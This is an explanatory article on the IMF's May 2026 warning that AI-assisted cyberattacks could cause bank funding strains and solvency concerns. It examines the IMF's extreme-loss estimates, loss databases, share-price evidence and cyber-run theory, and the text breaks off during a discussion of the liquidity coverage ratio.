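# How the IMF's May 2026 analysis links extreme cyber losses to bank funding and solvency stress

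## What the IMF said in May 2026, and the banking ideas behind it

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is an organisation of about 190 member countries that monitors the world's financial system, lends to governments in difficulty and advises them on economic policy. On 7 May 2026 it published a short article warning that cyberattacks could threaten financial stability and that advances in artificial intelligence (AI) add to the danger. Financial stability is the ability of banks, markets and payment systems to keep working under stress.

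A cyber incident is any event that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, or of the systems that hold it. An incident can be an accident, such as a faulty software update that stops a bank's app from working. A cyberattack is an incident that somebody causes on purpose, for instance by stealing customer records or by locking a firm's files and demanding a ransom.

### The May article

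The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), or the May article, is a blog post of about a thousand words. Tobias Adrian, the IMF's financial counsellor, wrote it with two staff experts, Tamas Gaidosch and Rangachary Ravikumar. It contains no new data, no model and no estimates. The IMF makes its central claim in one sentence near the top, warning that extreme losses from cyber incidents "could trigger funding strains, raise solvency concerns, and disrupt broader markets". A bank faces funding strain when its depositors and lenders withdraw their money, refuse to renew it or charge more for it. A bank is solvent if its assets are worth more than its debts.

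Press coverage somewhat overstated the post. Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats* (2026) calls it "a new report", and the headline of City AM's *IMF warns AI cyberattacks could trigger global financial crisis* uses the phrase "global financial crisis", which does not appear in the IMF's text.

The central sentence begins "IMF analysis suggests", so the warning draws on earlier work, almost certainly Chapter 3 of the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024 (the 2024 chapter). In it, Barbosa, Chen and colleagues wrote that extreme losses could cause "liquidity problems for firms and even jeopardize their solvency". The IMF's blog summary of the chapter, *Rising Cyber Threats Pose Serious Concerns for Financial Stability* (2024), is even closer to the May article's wording and, like that article, mentions funding problems before solvency. Ravikumar worked on both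 the chapter and the May article. In June, the three May authors and two colleagues published a longer treatment, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), and its account of the IMF's own work on cyber risk begins with the 2024 chapter.

In 2024, the IMF's claim about extreme cyber losses concerned firms in general. The 2024 chapter's example is Equifax, a US credit reporting agency that lost the data of about 150 million consumers in 2017. Two years later, the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook on the company's credit from stable to negative. Equifax takes no deposits, so it cannot face a depositor run. In May 2026, nearly the same sentence appeared in an article about the financial system, and readers naturally took it to be about banks. City AM reported liquidity pressures and solvency concerns "across banks and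 financial institutions". This change of subject affects how well the evidence supports the claim. The 2024 chapter does contain evidence on banks, but much of it concerns depositors withdrawing their money, which can happen even if the incident itself costs the bank little.

Most of the May article is about shared technology. Banks, exchanges and payment systems run on much the same software, cloud services and data networks, so a flaw in one of these can expose many institutions at once. Advanced AI models cut the time and cost of finding such flaws. The IMF is therefore more concerned with "correlated failures", in which several institutions fail at the same time, than with single breaches. It raised the issue in response to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model with exceptional hacking abilities that its developer, Anthropic, had released only under controls.

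Three points in the article explain why the IMF regards cyberattacks as a matter for financial authorities and not just IT departments. Attacks become more dangerous when attackers can find and exploit weaknesses at scale. Finance also shares digital infrastructure with energy, telecommunications and public services, so problems can spread between sectors. And reliance on a few software platforms, cloud providers or AI models increases the damage from any one weakness. An attack that hit several institutions at once could lead to lost confidence, interrupted payments, cash shortages and fire sales (forced, quick sales of assets below their ordinary value).

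The IMF did not say that any of this was imminent. It said the danger was limited in May 2026 because few people had access to the most capable AI tools and because the closed, specialised software that banks use is harder to target than open-source code. It expected both protections to weaken quickly. It also saw a large role for AI in defence, advised supervisors to plan for successful breaches, and thought that emerging and developing economies might be the most exposed because they have less to spend on security.

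### One small bank

A hypothetical bank with $100 million in assets can show what "funding strains" and "solvency concerns" mean and why they are different problems.

| What the bank owns | | Where the money came from | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liquid assets | 15 | Deposits | 90 |
| Loans | 85 | Capital | 10 |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

Deposits are the bank's debts to its customers, most of whom can ask for their money back at any time. Liquid assets are cash and assets the bank can turn into cash at once without a loss, such as government bonds. Loans are worth a good deal, but borrowers repay them over years. Capital is what would be left for the owners if the bank sold everything at its stated value and repaid its debts, which here is 100 minus 90, or 10. The bank cannot pay anybody with capital, because it is the difference between two totals and not a reserve of money.

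Now suppose that customers ask to withdraw 20 in a single week. The bank pays out its 15 of liquid assets and cannot pay the other 5. It is still solvent, because it has loans worth 85 against remaining deposits of 75, so its capital is 10, as before. But unless somebody lends it 5 against its loans, it may have to close, even though it owns more than enough to repay everyone eventually.

In the opposite case, no customer withdraws money, but borrowers default and the loans turn out to be worth 73. The bank's assets are now worth 88 and its deposits 90, so it is insolvent. It can still pay withdrawals as long as few enough customers make them, and it may last for months if nobody outside the bank can see what the loans are worth.

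Each problem can cause the other. The bank that was short of 5 might sell some loans in a hurry. If buyers offer 80 cents on the dollar, it has to sell loans worth 6.25 to raise the 5, and the loss of 1.25 reduces its capital from 10 to 8.75. Doubts about solvency can also cause a run, since customers who suspect that the loans are bad will not wait to find out. The IMF's phrase "solvency concerns" is well chosen because the concern alone can set off withdrawals, whatever the assets are really worth.

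Cyber incidents change this picture in two ways. The first is that a loss paid in cash reduces both liquid assets and capital. Suppose thieves steal 4, or the bank pays that much for repairs and fines. Liquid assets fall to 11, and because the bank's debts don't shrink in exchange, capital falls to 6. A withdrawal of 4 would have reduced only liquid assets, and a bad loan would have reduced only capital. How much the loss matters depends on its size relative to the bank, and a loss that would ruin a small bank may mean a bad quarter for a large one.

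A bank may also have plenty of liquid assets but be unable to reach them. In the IMF staff paper *Cyber Risk and Financial Stability*, Adelmann, Elliott and colleagues (2020) pointed out that system outages and cut communication links can keep otherwise healthy institutions from getting at their funding or assets. Our invented bank would still have 15 of liquid assets on its books, but customers who could not withdraw money would be unable to tell whether its computers had failed or it had run out of cash. Holding more government bonds does not help if the system for selling them is down.

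A bank is in trouble well before its capital reaches zero, because regulators set a minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets. Fewer banks have capital to spare above that minimum in a downturn than in a boom, so a cyber loss would be harder to absorb. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) reported in October, in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, that banks holding 22 percent of global banking assets would fall below regulatory limits under the IMF's adverse stress scenario, up from 18 percent a year earlier.

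### Three channels

Since 2020, the IMF has used three channels to explain how trouble at one bank can threaten the financial system: loss of confidence, lack of substitutes and interconnectedness. Barbosa and colleagues built the 2024 chapter around these channels and credited them to the 2020 staff paper, which Gaidosch co-wrote.

Part of the list dates from 2017, when the US Office of Financial Research, a unit of the Treasury, published its own three channels. The third was loss of data integrity, meaning that an attacker corrupts records so that nobody can trust them. Adelmann and colleagues replaced it with interconnectedness. They reasoned that corrupted data is a technical fault that does its damage by destroying confidence, so it belongs under the first channel.

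Loss of confidence is the channel most like an ordinary bank run. A cyber incident makes customers doubt that a bank is safe, or just that it can pay them tomorrow, so they move their money. Barbosa and colleagues call a mass withdrawal that begins this way a "cyber run." The resulting shortage of cash can then become a solvency problem and spread to the institutions that deal with the bank.

A cyberattack can also raise doubts about firms that were not attacked. Adelmann and colleagues note that Equifax's shares lost 35 percent of their value in the week after it announced its breach, and that shares of its two main competitors, TransUnion and Experian, fell by 13 and 6 percent respectively, although neither had reported a breach. This is decent evidence that investors generalise from one victim to similar companies, but it is weaker evidence about banks, because a withdrawal takes cash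 out of a company and a fall in its share price does not. They also cite the New Zealand stock exchange, which attackers flooded with internet traffic in August 2020. The trading system still worked, but the exchange halted trading because of concerns about market integrity.

The second channel does not require panic. In many countries, one or two large institutions hold securities on behalf of everyone else, or work out who owes what to whom after a day's trading. The same is true of financial market infrastructure, the payment, clearing and settlement systems through which banks and markets complete their transactions. If one of these stops, its users cannot switch to another provider and may be unable to pay, even if they still have full confidence in the institution.

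Interconnectedness can be financial or technological. Banks are financially connected when they lend to each other, hold the same assets, or rely on payments from some banks to pay others. Firms are technologically connected when they use the same software or cloud provider. Financial trouble starts at one bank and spreads to others, but a fault in a shared product does not have to spread, because it is already present in every institution that installed the product.

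These three channels overlap. Adelmann and colleagues discuss industry-wide technology under lack of substitutes, because a bank cannot quickly replace its core software, and again under interconnectedness. The May article's argument about AI falls almost entirely within this overlap. Barbosa and colleagues add routes that begin outside finance, such as an attack on the electricity grid that could stop banks from operating, or one on a government's debt office that could disrupt the market for that government's bonds.

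### The argument, step by step

Neither the May article nor the work behind it sets out the case as a chain of premises. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. A single cyber incident can cause a very large loss.
2. A cyber incident can drain a bank's funding.
3. Losses and withdrawals can threaten a bank's solvency.
4. When a bank or a payment system cannot make payments, trouble spreads to other banks and to markets.
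5. Because financial institutions share technology, one weakness can hit many of them at once.
6. AI makes such simultaneous hits more likely.

If all six hold, extreme cyber incidents could strain bank funding, put solvency in doubt and disrupt markets, and AI makes this more likely.

The first four premises rest on the older work. The 2024 chapter supports the first with a statistical estimate that a loss of about $2.5 billion can be expected once every ten years. Most of the May article rests on the last two, which Adrian and colleagues developed further in June. They are mainly concerned that AI lets attackers do familiar things faster, more often and against many more targets. The June paper, like the 2020 one, states that the views in it are its authors' own and not necessarily those of the IMF.

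The second premise in the list can be true where the first plays no part, so the list is not a single chain in which each step causes the next. The May sentence can be read as such a chain because it starts with extreme losses and moves on to funding and solvency. But a ransomware attack that kept customers out of their accounts for a week might start a run even if the bank spent almost nothing on repairs. A billion-dollar fine might not start one if the bank was large and profitable and could pay over several years. Evidence that direct losses are usually small therefore counts against a funding crisis caused by those losses, but not against one caused by disruption to customers.

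The fourth and fifth premises also describe two separate ways that trouble can affect many institutions rather than one. The fourth is contagion, where one institution's trouble causes trouble at others that were sound. The fifth is common-mode failure, where several institutions fail together because they depend on the same component or supplier. The distinction matters because healthy banks can lend to a single bank that cannot pay, or take over its customers, but there may be few healthy banks left to do so if the same fault has stopped forty.

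The sixth premise is that AI makes it more likely that one attack will disable many banks, but the May article gives no starting figure for that probability. If it was tiny, AI could multiply it several times over and it would still be small. The IMF's reasoning about the direction of the change is plausible, but a supervisor could not use it to work out how much capital or cash a bank should hold against such an attack.

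Past incidents are of little help in estimating the missing number. In 2024 Barbosa and colleagues wrote that cyber incidents "thus far have not been systemic", meaning that none had disrupted the financial system as a whole. The IMF added in its summary that there had been no significant cyber runs either. In 2020 Adelmann and colleagues had observed that most successful attacks, with some notable exceptions, hit one institution and do limited damage. So there was no past case in which all the steps in the argument had followed one another, and the evidence for them has to come from loss records, deposit data, simulations of payment networks and incidents in which only some of the steps occurred.

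Official concern has nonetheless grown since the May article. At the end of August 2026, Andrew Bailey called the cyber risk from the most advanced AI the "most immediate concern" facing the financial system, as Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to that system. In October, Vamvakidis and Wu counted cyberattacks among three key risks to global markets and described cyber disruptions as a "growing source of systemic risk". They gave a new figure for how quickly attackers exploit software flaws, but for the statement about systemic risk they cited the May article, which has no data of its own and cites the IMF's earlier analysis.

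## How large an extreme cyber loss could be

In the IMF's work, an "extreme loss" is the amount that the largest cyber loss at any single firm in a country exceeds in about one year out of ten. Barbosa and colleagues estimated this amount at $2.5 billion in the 2024 chapter. The estimate is based on a few dozen observations, and much of it depends on choices that the IMF describes only in an online annex.

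### What firms have reported

The loss data come from a commercial database compiled by Advisen, a US firm now part of the insurance software company Zywave. Its public sources include news reports, company filings, regulators' records and the websites where US states post breach notices. Barbosa and colleagues used a version with more than 170,000 events at about 90,000 companies. They left out privacy violations in which a firm collects, discloses or uses people's data without permission. They also counted only direct losses, meaning repairs, fines, ransoms and income lost while systems were down. This excludes indirect losses (lost customers, a damaged reputation and later spending on security), which firms seldom report.

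Most cyber incidents cause small losses. The median reported loss was about $0.4 million, and three quarters of reported losses were below $2.8 million. Attacks cost more than accidents, but even the median attack cost only about $0.5 million. A few incidents, however, cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Newer figures from the same database are similarly skewed. The *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), from the US research firm Cyentia Institute, put the median loss for 2015 to 2024 at $603,000 and the mean at $14 million. The mean is 23 times the median because a handful of very large losses pull it up.

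Some of the costliest cyber incidents on record were processing errors, so a bank that prepares only for attacks overlooks them. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) broke down the Advisen losses by type in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*. They found that 39 computer processing errors cost an average of $86 million each, while 110 cases of extortion averaged $0.6 million. With so few processing errors and a median cost of $2.6 million, one or two very large losses could account for most of the $86 million average.

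Equifax paid more than $1 billion in penalties after its 2017 breach, according to the IMF. It recorded only $114.0 million of breach costs in 2017, net of insurance, on revenue of $3.4 billion. It made a profit of $587.3 million that year, and its earnings per share rose by 20 percent. Most of the costs came later, as lawsuits and regulators' cases ended. Equifax's latest security report (2026) also refers to a $3 billion overhaul of its security and technology. The breach presumably explains some of that spending, but a company like Equifax would have had to modernise its systems anyway, and none of the spending would count as a direct loss.

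The firm survived a loss of nearly two years' profit, largely because it was profitable and could pay over time. The case also shows that a recent loss can be several times larger than the figure in a database, even when the firm has reported honestly.

### Fitting a curve to the largest losses

Nobody can estimate the chance of a $2.5 billion loss by counting such losses, because there are too few of them. Barbosa and colleagues instead used a generalized extreme value distribution, a family of curves for the largest item in a large batch. Engineers use the same curves to work out how high a dam must be when the record of floods is short. In the online annex, the IMF's *Cyber Risk* (2024), the procedure has four steps:

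1. Take all recorded losses in a country in one year and keep only the largest. The IMF dropped countries with fewer than ten recorded losses a year, which left 6,949 losses in 13 countries, including the United States, Japan, India and several in Europe, from 2012 to 2022.
2. Divide that largest loss by the average operating income of firms in the country (the profit from their ordinary business). This puts countries with large firms and countries with small ones on the same footing.
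3. Find the curve that best fits these ratios. It has three parameters. The location, μ, moves the whole curve towards smaller or larger losses. The scale, σ, stretches it. The shape, ξ, sets how quickly losses become rarer as they get bigger. Location and scale can differ between countries, but all countries share one shape.
4. Average the location and scale across countries, giving more weight to those with larger maximum losses, and convert the result back into dollars.

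If M is the largest loss of the year, the curve gives the probability that M stays at or below some amount x:

P(M ≤ x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

Turned round, the same formula gives the loss that the year's maximum will stay below with probability p:

Q(p) = μ + (σ/ξ) × [(−ln p)^(−ξ) − 1]

Setting p to 0.5 gives the median, the level that the largest loss exceeds in half of all years. Setting it to 0.9 gives the level exceeded in one year out of ten. Barbosa and colleagues published both for 2017 and 2021:

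| Largest loss in a country and year | 2017 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All firms, median year | $58 million | $141 million |
| All firms, one year in ten | $536 million | $2.49 billion |
| Financial firms, median year | $21 million | $152 million |
| Financial firms, one year in ten | $285 million | $2.25 billion |

These figures are the basis for the IMF's statement that extreme losses have more than quadrupled since 2017. For financial firms alone, the increase is nearly eightfold.

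The table puts the 2021 median at $141 million for all firms and $152 million for financial firms. These numbers cannot both be right, because financial firms are a subset of all firms, so the largest loss among all firms in a country can never be smaller than the largest among its financial firms. The two estimates may weight the countries differently, or the gap may be noise. The gap is small, but it is a good reason not to read these figures to three digits.

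### What "once every ten years" means

The curve describes the worst loss among all the firms in a country, so $2.5 billion is not a loss that any given firm should expect once a decade. Barbosa and colleagues make this sound like a single firm's risk in a chart heading that begins "The probability of a firm experiencing an extreme loss of $2.5 billion". If a country had 10,000 firms, all equally at risk, the chance that a particular one would suffer such a loss in a given year would be roughly one in 100,000.

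In reality firms are not equally at risk, because losses on this scale mostly happen to big companies. The Cyentia Institute sorted losses by the revenue of the victim:

| Annual revenue | Median loss | Loss that 5 percent of incidents exceed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than $10 billion | $2.2 million | $266.2 million |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $1.8 million | $61.8 million |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $466,700 | $12.3 million |
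| Less than $100 million | $357,000 | $9.1 million |

"Once every ten years" is also an average. With a 10 percent chance each year, a country has about a 65 percent chance of at least one such loss in a decade.

The IMF's other way of expressing the estimate is harder to defend. Barbosa and colleagues equate the $2.5 billion to about 800 percent of the average firm's operating income and conclude that such a loss could threaten the affected firm's liquidity and solvency. That implies an average operating income of about $300 million. But a firm that loses $2.5 billion is unlikely to be average, so the loss should be compared with that firm's own income. The IMF acknowledges in the annex that it could not match enough of the recorded losses to the victims' accounts. Because the 800 percent figure compares a country's worst loss with an average firm's income, it overstates the danger if, as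 the Cyentia figures suggest, the worst losses usually fall on the largest companies.

The estimate is also limited to countries with at least ten recorded losses a year. More than 80 percent of the events in the Advisen database affected US organisations, according to Malavasi and colleagues. Since countries with larger losses also weigh more in the average, the estimate probably describes a country much like the United States. It almost entirely leaves out the emerging and developing economies that the IMF thought might be most exposed in May 2026.

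### The one-in-a-hundred-years loss

Disaster planners often want an estimate of a loss expected less than once in ten years. The IMF published no such estimate, but the formula and the two 2021 quantiles are enough to calculate one.

With the baseline shape parameter ξ of 1.32, the term (−ln p)^(−ξ) is 1.6 for the median loss, 19.5 for the one-in-ten-years loss and 434 for the one-in-a-hundred-years loss. The median loss is $141 million and the one-in-ten-years loss is $2.49 billion, so each unit of the term adds about $131 million. Going from 19.5 to 434 therefore adds about $54 billion, which brings the one-in-a-hundred-years loss to about $57 billion.

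That is an enormous loss for one firm, and the estimate depends heavily on the shape parameter, which ranged from 0.88 to 2.12 across the six versions of the model the IMF tried. If the published median and one-in-ten-years loss stay fixed, changing the shape to 0.88 lowers the one-in-a-hundred-years loss to about $23 billion, while changing it to 2.12 raises the loss to close to $350 billion, about 15 times as much. The data are hardly any use for choosing between these shapes, because the 46 observations include few or no once-a-century events.

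*Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) gives the rule that the average loss is finite only if the shape parameter is below 1. Among the most extreme losses, with a shape of 1.32, a loss that is ten times rarer is about 21 times larger. Each tenfold step towards rarer events therefore adds about twice as much to the average as the step before, and the total grows without limit. With a shape of 0.88, a loss that is ten times rarer is only about 7.6 times larger, so each step adds less than the one before and the average is finite.

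A firm's losses cannot be infinite, even if its customers and creditors bear part of them. In practice, the result means that the average of past losses is a poor guide to future ones, because a single new case can exceed everything recorded before. An insurer that based its premiums on that average would risk charging too little to cover such a case.

The IMF's figures do not settle whether the shape is above 1. The baseline estimate is 1.32 with a standard deviation of 0.22, so it lies less than one and a half standard deviations above 1. The choice of baseline is also debatable. The IMF says it chose on the "intuitiveness of the results" and on two standard measures of model fit, AIC and BIC, for which lower scores are better. Among the four versions fitted to the same 46 observations, the one with a shape of 0.88, which implies a finite average, has the lowest score on both. The IMF would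 have picked that version on AIC and BIC alone, so intuitiveness must have decided the choice.

Other researchers do find very heavy tails, however. Malavasi and colleagues used the Hill estimator, which is based on how far apart the largest individual losses are. They concluded that cyber losses generally have an infinite mean in every industry and for every kind of incident. Their typical estimates correspond to a shape above 2, well beyond the IMF's baseline. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) also finds heavy tails across all sectors and types of incident, though a heavy tail need not mean an infinite mean. Both studies confirm that the result does not depend on the IMF's method, but all three analyses used Advisen data, so any flaw in that database would affect them all.

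### Weak points in the estimate

The model is fitted to far fewer observations than the 6,949 losses in the data, because the method keeps only the largest loss for each country in each year. Thirteen countries over eleven years could have supplied 143 observations, but the IMF had 57, of which the baseline uses 46. The model also gives each country its own constant for location and another for scale. If all 13 countries are in the baseline, the IMF had to use those 46 observations to estimate 26 constants, the effects of the control variables and the shape. The IMF deliberately chose loose starting assumptions, so they do little to stabilize the estimates.

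The claim that extreme losses have quadrupled is also problematic because the equations in the IMF's annex include no term for the year. Location and scale depend on country-specific constants and on characteristics such as a country's economic size, telecommunications infrastructure and how closely its foreign policy aligns with that of its investors' home countries. The rise between 2017 and 2021 must therefore come from changes in those characteristics, in firms' operating income or in the weights given to different countries. Some of the rise may reflect a real increase in cyber risk, but the model was not designed to measure such an increase.

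The IMF also notes that the one-in-ten-years figure "fluctuates substantially over time", so the size of any increase depends heavily on which two years one compares. The Equifax breach is a rough check on the 2017 figure. It happened that year, when the model put the one-in-ten-years loss at $536 million, and the company's penalties came to about twice that. This suggests that the 2017 figure may have been too low, in which case the later increase was smaller than fourfold. One such loss doesn't refute the model, though, because losses should exceed the one-in-ten-years figure about one year in ten.

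Many cyber losses go unreported because firms have little reason to publicise a breach and many countries do not require them to. Malavasi and colleagues started with 132,126 events and could use only 3,792, under 3 percent, because the rest lacked a loss figure or basic facts about the firm. The missing losses are probably generally smaller than the reported ones, since a listed company can hide a $100,000 loss much more easily than a $1 billion one. If so, the true median is below $0.4 million, and the largest losses, the only ones the extreme-value method uses, are the best recorded.

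Delays, by contrast, make the largest losses look too small. Barbosa and colleagues warn that late reports may lead to underestimates for recent years, and the Equifax penalties grew for years after the breach. The extreme-value data end in 2021 according to the chapter and in 2022 according to the annex, so the last observations were only a year or two old when the IMF published its results in April 2024. Some of those losses were probably still growing.

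The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) provides at least one outside check on the size of the tail. It collected the 103 largest cyber losses of 2015 to 2019, which had a median of $47 million and totaled $18 billion. Five exceeded $1 billion, or one a year worldwide. On the IMF's 2017 curve, with a shape of 1.32, a country's largest loss in a year has about a 6 percent chance of exceeding $1 billion. If all 13 countries faced those odds, one of them would pass $1 billion a little less than once a year. Billion-dollar losses therefore occur about as often as the IMF's curve implies, though the agreement is rough, partly because the 13 countries are so different. No comparable check exists for losses of $20 billion or more.

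The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Xtreme Edition* also found that finance was one of the two sectors with the most extreme losses. The IMF's similar estimates for financial firms and for all firms are therefore plausible, even if the medians are in the wrong order.

### What share prices reveal about indirect losses

Direct losses don't include business lost when customers leave. To account for this, Barbosa and colleagues used share prices, reasoning that investors who learn of an incident will reduce a company's market value by the total amount they expect the incident to cost.

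The study covered 836 incidents at listed firms between January 2012 and May 2023. For each firm, it estimated how the shares normally moved with the national market, its dividends and its earnings, using at least 120 days of data from before the incident. It then measured how far the shares departed from that pattern on the day of the incident and over the next two days. To keep cases separate, it excluded any incident that came within a year of another at the same firm.

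The researchers found no significant effect on share prices across all incidents. After the 644 malicious ones, shares fell by an average of 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points more than expected, which the researchers describe as a statistically weak result. Shares in small firms, the quarter of the sample with the fewest assets, fell by 0.3 to almost 0.6 percent. Disruptions of networks and websites had the largest effect of any type of incident. This fits the idea that being unable to serve customers can hurt a firm more than the cost of repairs.

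Barbosa and colleagues translate these reactions into losses of up to $90 million of market value, which they note is far more than the direct losses firms report. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the calculation, according to the IMF, uses only the cases in which the shares did worse than expected. Even if cyber incidents had no effect, about half of all companies would do worse than expected over any few days by chance. A company worth $10 billion loses $90 million of market value when its shares fall by 0.9 percent, which happens often. The fall in market value also exceeded the reported direct loss in about 90 percent of cases, but the typical direct loss is so small that almost any dip in a large company's shares will be bigger.

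The IMF also excluded firms in public and administrative services from its sample, and it counted consumer credit reporting agencies such as Equifax in that group. The averages therefore apparently omit the 35 percent fall in Equifax's shares that Adelmann and colleagues reported.

The study is good evidence that investors barely react to ordinary cyber incidents. It provides limited evidence about extreme ones, because an average over hundreds of small cases would hardly change if two or three firms had collapsed. It also measures shareholders' expected losses. Depositors may react differently, because they can withdraw their money but gain nothing if the bank does well.

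### Losses across the whole financial sector

An earlier IMF working paper, *Cyber Risk for the Financial Sector* (Bouveret 2018), estimated that all financial institutions together might lose an average of $97 billion a year to cyberattacks, equal to 9 percent of the net income of a sample of 7,947 banks. In one year out of a hundred, losses would exceed $201 billion. In a severe scenario, with twice as many attacks as in the worst year on record, the average rose to $268 billion, or 26 percent of the banks' net income.

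Bouveret's figures are yearly totals for all incidents across many countries, and he calculated them differently, so they are not comparable with the $2.5 billion, which is the largest loss at one firm in one country. He assumed that attacks occur at random and average about 990 a year, as in Advisen's data for 2011 to 2016. He drew a loss for each attack from a probability distribution, added up the year's losses, and repeated this 10,000 times to see how the totals varied.

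The loss curve came from another source, a collection of press reports maintained by ORX, an association of financial institutions that share data on operational risk. The collection covered 341 cyberattacks on financial firms from 2009 to 2017, about a third of which had a loss figure. Among those with a figure, the average loss was $66 million and the median was $4.7 million. One payment fraud, which affected more than 30 Brazilian banks, accounted for about $4 billion of the $6.5 billion total. Bouveret used one curve for losses up to $119 million and another, with a heavier tail, for larger losses, to allow for huge losses that had not yet happened.

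That heavier tail raises Bouveret's estimate considerably. With a simpler lognormal curve, which he says fits the historical losses better, the average annual total drops from $97 billion to $38 billion. His tail is still much thinner than the IMF's later one. Its shape parameter is 0.45, so the average loss is finite and the simulated total is stable. When he ran a million simulations instead of 10,000, the average only moved from $97 billion to $101 billion. With a shape parameter of 1.32, the average would have tended to keep growing with the number of simulations.

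Even the lower of Bouveret's totals, $97 billion, is far above recorded losses. Barbosa and colleagues counted almost $12 billion of direct losses reported by financial firms over the two decades from 2004, or about $0.6 billion a year, which makes Bouveret's figure some 160 times the yearly average. Under-reporting explains part of the gap. Bouveret noted that UK financial authorities received reports of only 49 cyberattacks in 2017. But his method probably explains more. He took loss sizes from attacks whose dollar losses had been reported in the news and applied them to every attack in a different database, most of which probably caused much smaller losses. He lists the mixing of the two datasets among his caveats and calls the results illustrative.

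Bouveret also found that, in the ORX data, an institution's direct loss was generally unrelated to its size, and the largest losses were concentrated among smaller institutions. This may be more useful than the totals. If it holds more widely, financial firms' losses are not proportional to their capacity to absorb them. The Cyentia figures instead show larger losses at larger firms, but they cover all industries, and Bouveret had only about a hundred losses to work with. Whether losses scale with size matters most for small banks, which have less capital to absorb a given loss.

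### Loss records from 2025 and 2026

More recent data show losses rising overall, but not for every type of incident. The Cyentia Institute found that, after adjusting for inflation, the median loss rose from about $190,000 in 2008 to almost $3 million in 2024, and the loss exceeded by one incident in ten rose from $6.0 million to $28.5 million. Finance was among the sectors with rising losses. The one-in-ten loss grew from $5.0 million to $27.6 million for ransomware but fell from $221.3 million to $7.4 million for other break-ins to computer systems. Changes in disclosure rules and delays in reporting losses could explain some of both trends.

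Allianz Commercial's *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain* reports that the severity of the insurer's cyber claims fell by more than 50 percent in the first half of 2025, and that large claims became about 30 percent less frequent. It attributes this to larger companies' spending on security, detection and response. The figures cover six months and about 300 claims from one insurer, whose customers are probably better protected than most.

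Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026) summarises a study of claims over a longer period by the insurance broker Willis. Willis examined 5,500 claims from 95 countries between January 2013 and January 2026, on which insurers had paid around $1 billion, or about $180,000 per claim. It concluded that insurance adequately covers more than 95 percent of the average data breach loss and 90 percent of the average loss to the insured firm itself. Insurers therefore bear much of the cost of ordinary incidents at insured firms.

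Insurance claims are a poor guide to extreme losses because a policy pays only up to its limit. Bouveret cites an average limit of about $3 million for policies bought in 2016. Limits have no doubt risen since, but a firm that lost $2.5 billion would still bear nearly all of it. In the Willis study, payments on all 5,500 claims over thirteen years total less than half that amount.

None of these newer figures directly updates the IMF's estimate. Cyentia tracks the loss that one incident in ten exceeds, which is roughly a ninetieth of $2.5 billion, and a trend in losses of that size need not hold for much larger ones. All of the records also end before April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so they cannot reflect any effect of the newest AI models on the size of losses.

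A loss can be ruinous without being extreme in the IMF's sense. Cyentia compared each loss with the victim's annual revenue and found that the typical incident in 2024 cost 0.65 percent of revenue, but the worst one in twenty cost more than a full year's revenue.

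## How a cyber incident can drain a bank's funding

A cyber incident can drive away a bank's depositors even if the bank loses little money. A company that has to pay wages on Friday is safer with a bank that has lost $100 million but is still open than with one that has lost $1 million and is offline.

### What makes a cyber run different

In an ordinary bank run, customers fear that the bank won't be able to repay everyone. In the standard model, which the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published in 1983, a run can happen even if the bank's loans are sound, because anyone who expects others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw first.

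*Cyber Runs* (Duffie and Younger, 2019) examines runs that begin when customers fear that they will lose access to their accounts or that the bank's records of their balances are wrong. It focuses mainly on wholesale deposits, which belong to companies, investment funds and other institutions and mostly exceed the insured limit. These customers need their deposits at short notice to make payments. If an attack freezes an account for two days, its owner may miss those payments, even if the bank later returns all the money.

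In ordinary runs, a bank's long-standing customers are slower to leave. Duffie and Younger expect this loyalty to count for less in a cyber run, because customers who move money to keep it usable are not questioning the bank's creditworthiness. They also expect faster withdrawals, since technical failures unfold more quickly than credit problems. Plenty of capital reassures customers who fear losses on loans, but it may not calm those who worry that their payments won't go through tomorrow.

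If an attack takes down all of a bank's payment systems, customers who want to withdraw their money cannot do so until the systems work again, so the first withdrawals may be from other banks. Duffie and Younger describe how news of an attack on one bank could lead wholesale customers of another to withdraw their money, because that bank now seems more likely to be under attack too. They point to the 2008 run on US money market funds, which followed one fund's losses on debt of the failed investment bank Lehman Brothers. Most of the money withdrawn came from funds with no significant exposure to Lehman.

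An outage at the attacked bank resembles the old practice of suspending withdrawals to stop a run. It gives managers time to raise cash and explain what happened, but it may make customers more eager to leave afterwards. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026), a historical study, notes that a suspension can reduce confidence and lead depositors to switch banks.

Depositors may also lose confidence slowly. *Modeling Trust and Liquidity Under Payment System Stress* (2026) simulates depositors who remember failed payments, and finds that a long series of failures can lead to a run. The simulation assumes this behavior, so it isn't evidence that real depositors act this way.

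### Whether the largest US banks could pay

Regulators already require large banks to prepare for withdrawals. Their main tool is the liquidity coverage ratio (LCR), a bank's high-quality liquid assets divided by the net cash it would lose in 30 days of stress. The ratio must be at least 100 percent. To calculate the cash loss, regulators assign each kind of deposit a run-off rate, the share they assume depositors would withdraw. In the US rule that Duffie and Younger describe, the rate is 3 percent for stable retail deposits, 25 percent for operational wholesale deposits and 40 percent for other wholesale deposits.

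Customers use operational deposits for payroll, payments and settling trades. The rule assigns these deposits a lower outflow rate than other wholesale deposits because a company cannot easily move its payroll account to another bank. Duffie and Younger argue that operational deposits are in principle the most exposed in a cyber run, because their owners need them every day. The rule therefore treats as relatively stable some of the deposits that customers are most likely to withdraw after a cyber incident.

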